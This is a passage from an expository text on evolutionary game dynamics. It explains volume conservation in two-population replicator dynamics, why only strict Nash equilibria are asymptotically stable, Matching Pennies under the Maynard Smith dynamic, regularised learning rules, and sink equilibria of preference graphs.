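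The share of Hawks started near one half and rose quickly with both one population and two. The rise fits the theory for two populations as well, because Hawk earns more than Dove in both until the share of Hawks in one of them passes two thirds. With one population, play then converged closely to the mixed equilibrium, although everyone would have earned 9 if all had played Dove. With two populations, Oprea and colleagues saw play move clearly towards one of the asymmetric equilibria.

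Earlier experiments had given much weaker results. In one by Friedman, with 10 to 16 simultaneous rounds per game, two-population play stayed within two players of the mixed equilibrium in 81 per cent of cases, but came within one player of a predicted asymmetric equilibrium in only 14 per cent. A saddle at the mixed equilibrium could produce this pattern if play ends too soon, because two populations that start out alike first approach the saddle and then leave it slowly.

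The experiment supports the prediction that better-paid strategies grow, but it is not evidence of imitation in particular. When there were two populations, subjects saw their own payoff and the average choices and payoffs of their opponents, but not how others in their own population were doing, so they had no one suitable to copy.

### The volume argument

Hawk-Dove is an example of a general result that follows from Liouville's formula. By this formula, the volume of a region that moves with the flow changes at a rate equal to the integral of the divergence over that region. The divergence is the sum of the derivatives of each coordinate's velocity with respect to that coordinate. If it is zero everywhere, every region keeps its volume.

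In two-population Hawk-Dove the divergence is not zero, but a change of speed makes it so. Divide both velocities by the positive number $xy(1-x)(1-y)$. The paths in the interior follow the same curves, now with velocities

$$\frac{1-2y}{y(1-y)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1-2x}{x(1-x)}.$$

The velocity of $x$ no longer depends on $x$, and the velocity of $y$ no longer depends on $y$, so the divergence is zero and the flow preserves volume. An interior state therefore cannot be asymptotically stable, because some neighbourhood of it would then contract to a point and its volume would go to zero.

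With more strategies, the factor to divide by is the product of all shares in both populations. Logarithms of ratios give the same result without any change of speed. Let $u_i = \log(x_i/x_n)$ and $v_j = \log(y_j/y_m)$, where $n$ and $m$ are the last strategies in the two lists. Then

$$\dot u_i = (Ay)_i - (Ay)_n, \qquad \dot v_j = (B^{T}x)_j - (B^{T}x)_m.$$

The rates of change of the $u$'s depend only on the $v$'s, and vice versa, so volume is again constant. The argument fails for a single population because its members meet each other. In single-population Hawk-Dove, for example, $\log(x/(1-x))$ changes at rate $1-2x$, which falls as $x$ rises, so nearby states move closer together.

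This argument does not apply to corners. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, all interior paths lead to the corner where both populations defect. In log-ratio coordinates this corner is infinitely far away, so a region can move towards it forever without losing volume.

### Only strict equilibria are asymptotically stable

The volume argument leads to the result that, under the standard replicator dynamic with a separate population for each role, a state is asymptotically stable exactly when it is a strict Nash equilibrium. Hofbauer and Sigmund credit the version of Ritzberger and Weibull's paper published in 1995 with extending this result from two roles to any number.

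We already know that strict equilibria are asymptotically stable. To prove the converse, suppose a state is asymptotically stable, and consider the face containing only the strategies it uses. The state lies in the interior of this face, and by support invariance the dynamics on the face are those of a smaller game. If any population used more than one strategy, the volume argument would apply to the smaller game and rule out asymptotic stability, so the state must be pure. If it were not strict, an unused strategy in one population would earn at least as much as the one in use. If that population alone shifted slightly towards the unused strategy, its payoffs would stay constant because the other populations had not changed. The population would then either stay where it was or move further from the original state, which contradicts asymptotic stability.

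The same argument shows that no closed set of interior states is asymptotically stable, so two populations cannot converge to an attracting cycle there, as a single population with four strategies can. Mixed equilibria are not evolutionarily stable either, because a mutant whose opponents all come from another population never meets others of its kind. An alternative best reply therefore earns exactly as much as the incumbent strategy, and only strict equilibria are evolutionarily stable.

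A mixed equilibrium can still be Lyapunov stable. In a zero-sum game with an interior equilibrium, a sum of relative entropies, which measures distance from the equilibrium, stays constant along each path. Hofbauer and Sigmund conjectured that an isolated interior equilibrium is stable only if the game can be made zero-sum by rescaling one side's payoffs and making changes that don't affect either side's incentives.

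### Matching Pennies: when speed affects stability

The Maynard Smith dynamic divides each population's replicator equation by that population's average payoff. With two populations, these averages can differ, so the division can change whether an equilibrium is stable.

In Matching Pennies, each player shows Heads or Tails. The row player wins 1 from the column player if they match and loses 1 otherwise. With $x$ and $y$ for the shares of Heads, the standard dynamic is

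$$\dot x = 2x(1-x)(2y-1), \qquad \dot y = -2y(1-y)(2x-1).$$

The product $P = x(1-x)\,y(1-y)$ is constant, so paths go around the equilibrium $(1/2, 1/2)$ on closed curves.

The Maynard Smith version needs positive payoffs, so add a constant $k > 1$ to all of them. This has no effect on the standard version. Let $s = (2x-1)(2y-1)$. The row population then earns $k+s$ on average and the column population $k-s$. Dividing each velocity by the corresponding average gives

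$$\frac{d}{dt}\log P = -\frac{2s}{k+s} + \frac{2s}{k-s} = \frac{4s^2}{k^2-s^2}.$$

The product now rises except when one population is evenly split, and every interior path spirals in to the equilibrium. The winning population is always moving away from an even split. Its higher average payoff slows it down, while the losing population returns more quickly.

The pull is weak near the centre. With $k = 2$, the distance to the centre takes about 600 units of time, or nearly 50 turns, to fall from 0.1 to 0.05. A larger $k$ makes the pull weaker because the proportional difference between the two averages is smaller.

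The strict-equilibrium theorem therefore does not hold for all imitative dynamics. Ritzberger and Weibull extended one part of it, that no attractor lies in the interior of a face, to dynamics in which a population moves at least as fast when its average payoff is higher. In the Maynard Smith version, a population moves more slowly when its average payoff is higher. Hofbauer and Sigmund report that which version applies can depend on how many people an imitator observes. In games like Matching Pennies, imitators who observe at least two others stabilise the equilibrium, and their dynamic approaches the Maynard Smith version as the number observed grows.

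*The Stabilisation of Equilibria in Evolutionary Game Dynamics through Mutation* (2019) shows that mutation can have a similar effect. If agents in both populations switch strategy at random at rate $\mu$, the eigenvalues at the centre of Matching Pennies change from $\pm i$ to $-2\mu \pm i$, so any positive mutation rate makes it asymptotically stable. In Hawk-Dove they change from $\pm\tfrac12$ to $\pm\tfrac12 - 2\mu$. The mixed equilibrium stays a saddle unless $\mu$ exceeds 1/4, so a small amount of mutation does not stop the two populations from specialising.

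### Regularised learning

The equations for separate populations also describe individual players who adjust their own mixed strategies, with a player's probabilities in place of a population's shares. In a widely used family of learning rules called follow-the-regularised-leader, each player adds up what every strategy would have earned so far. The player then chooses the mixture $p$ that maximises

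$$p\cdot(\text{total payoffs}) - h(p),$$

where the convex function $h$ penalises mixtures that concentrate on few strategies. If $h(p) = \sum_i p_i\log p_i$, the mixture follows the replicator dynamic. If $h$ is half the squared length of $p$, the result is a dynamic related to the projection dynamic, under which a strategy's probability can reach zero in finite time and later become positive again.

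Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2020) proved in *No-regret learning and mixed Nash equilibria* that only strict equilibria can be asymptotically stable under any of these rules. They assume that unused strategies earn strictly less at every equilibrium, which is true in almost all games. They measure volume in the space of total payoffs. A player's total payoffs grow at rates that depend only on what the others do, so the divergence is zero for every game and penalty. For the replicator dynamic, differences between total payoffs are the log-ratios used above, up to a constant. Rules that let strategies disappear need a separate argument at the boundary, because support invariance no longer holds.

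The result holds even when players do not know what unused strategies would have earned. *Survival of the strictest* (2021) covers players who observe only the payoff of the action they took, or payoffs with random errors. With suitably small steps and enough experimentation, an equilibrium in a generic game is asymptotically stable in a probabilistic sense exactly when it is strict. *Higher Order Game Dynamics* (2012) similarly finds that, when payoffs drive the acceleration of the shares instead of their velocity, only strict equilibria attract all nearby states that start at rest.

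### Could another dynamic always reach equilibrium?

Matching Pennies has no strict equilibrium, so no state of that game is asymptotically stable under the standard dynamic. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell had earlier proved that no dynamic in a large class, which includes the replicator dynamic, leads to Nash equilibrium in every game. In this class, players do not respond to each other's payoffs. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) dropped that restriction in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, allowing any continuous rule that determines the next state from the current one, without randomness or memory.

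Milionis and colleagues prove that there is a game in which no dynamic has exactly the Nash equilibria as its chain recurrent states. A state is chain recurrent if the dynamic can return to it when arbitrarily small jumps are allowed along the way. This is a broad notion of where a dynamic ends up, which includes rest points, cycles, and loops of rest points joined by paths.

The game has two players with three strategies each, and its Nash equilibria form a closed loop with six sides. If every path were attracted to the loop in the required sense, the loop would have to share certain topological properties with the set of all mixed states. It does not, because the loop has a hole and the set of all mixed states has none. So every dynamic either has recurrent states that are not equilibria or moves away from some of the equilibria for good. Dynamics can also fail to converge, in a corresponding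 sense, to approximate equilibria, in which no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating. For payoffs between 0 and 1 and $\varepsilon$ up to about 0.09, this failure occurs in a set of games with positive measure.

*On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) points out that a trivial dynamic reaches equilibrium from every state in every game by choosing one Nash equilibrium and moving straight towards it. The impossibility theorem concerns a stronger requirement, that some Lyapunov function falls wherever the state is not an equilibrium and takes the same value on all connected equilibria. The theorem applies only to games with unusual ties, and in games without them some dynamics satisfy even this stronger requirement.

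The trivial dynamic is unsatisfactory because players must know an equilibrium before they can take the first step. Biggar and colleagues therefore conjecture that the real obstacle is computational. They expect that if some dynamic converged to equilibrium in every game and each step were easy to compute, Nash equilibria would also be easy to compute, which computer scientists generally doubt. This does not follow immediately, because a dynamic with easy steps might need exponentially many of them. Biggar and colleagues prove weaker statements for particular dynamics and show that the most common style of proof is unlikely to settle the conjecture.

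### Attractors and the graph of profitable deviations

If populations need not reach an equilibrium, we can ask which sets of states attract them. One approach starts from the pure profiles, the combinations of one pure strategy for each role. The preference graph has an arrow from one profile to another if they differ in a single player's strategy and that player earns more at the second. It depends only on the order of payoffs. A sink equilibrium is a set of profiles in which following arrows can lead from any member to any other, and no arrow leads out of the set. The sink equilibria of Hawk-Dove are its two strict equilibria. In Matching Pennies, the four profiles form a cycle, which is the only sink equilibrium.

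*Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2025) starts from a theorem of Biggar and Shames that every attractor of the replicator dynamic contains at least one sink equilibrium. An attractor here is an asymptotically stable set with no smaller one inside it. The proof combines the volume argument with support invariance. Volume conservation prevents an attractor from lying entirely in the interior of a face, so it must contain a corner. Each arrow from that corner is an invariant edge along which the population moves to another corner, so the attractor must contain the second corner too. Following the arrows eventually leads to a sink equilibrium. A game has finitely many sink equilibria, so it has finitely many attractors, even if the motion on them is chaotic.

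Biggar and Papadimitriou disproved Biggar and Shames's conjecture that each attractor contains exactly one sink equilibrium and each sink equilibrium lies in an attractor. Each arrow represents a deviation by one population, while in the dynamic several populations move at once. In Hawk-Dove, a path along the diagonal leads from near the all-Dove corner to the mixed equilibrium, where all four profiles have positive probability. Suppose Hawk-Dove is part of a larger game, with a sink equilibrium that contains every Hawk-Dove profile except all-Hawk. An attractor that contains the all-Dove corner must then also contain the mixed equilibrium, which gives positive probability to the excluded all-Hawk profile. In some games, such paths connect one sink equilibrium to another, so that two sink equilibria share an attractor or one lies in no attractor.

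For some classes of games, the graph alone determines the attractors. According to the survey *Preference graphs* (2025), a zero-sum game has a unique sink equilibrium, which determines its unique attractor. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) reports that a sink equilibrium consisting of a single cycle is an attractor regardless of the sizes of the payoff differences. It also cites a family of three-player games in which the replicator dynamic approaches a cycle of six profiles, and payoffs on this cycle can be arbitrarily higher than at the Nash equilibrium.

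In general, stability depends on the sizes of payoffs as well as on which deviations are profitable. Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos (2026), in *What preferences can—and cannot—predict in multi-agent online learning*, prove for a broad class of regularised learning rules that no profitable deviation leads from a pure profile in an asymptotically stable set to one outside it. A face is asymptotically stable if and only if this condition holds with ties counted as profitable, whereas with a single population, closure under weakly better replies was sufficient but not necessary. For other sets of profiles, the condition is not sufficient. Abbadi and colleagues construct a game in which three players have two strategies each. No profitable deviation leaves a certain set of profiles, yet paths that start arbitrarily close to the region it spans drift away.

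They also prove that if following the arrows can lead from every profile to every other, no set smaller than the whole state space is an attractor. Matching Pennies is such a game. Under the Maynard Smith version, its graph is the same, but its central equilibrium attracts every interior path. The graph can therefore be used to predict attractors only for dynamics that conserve volume in a suitable sense, which payoff-monotone dynamics need not do when there are several populations.
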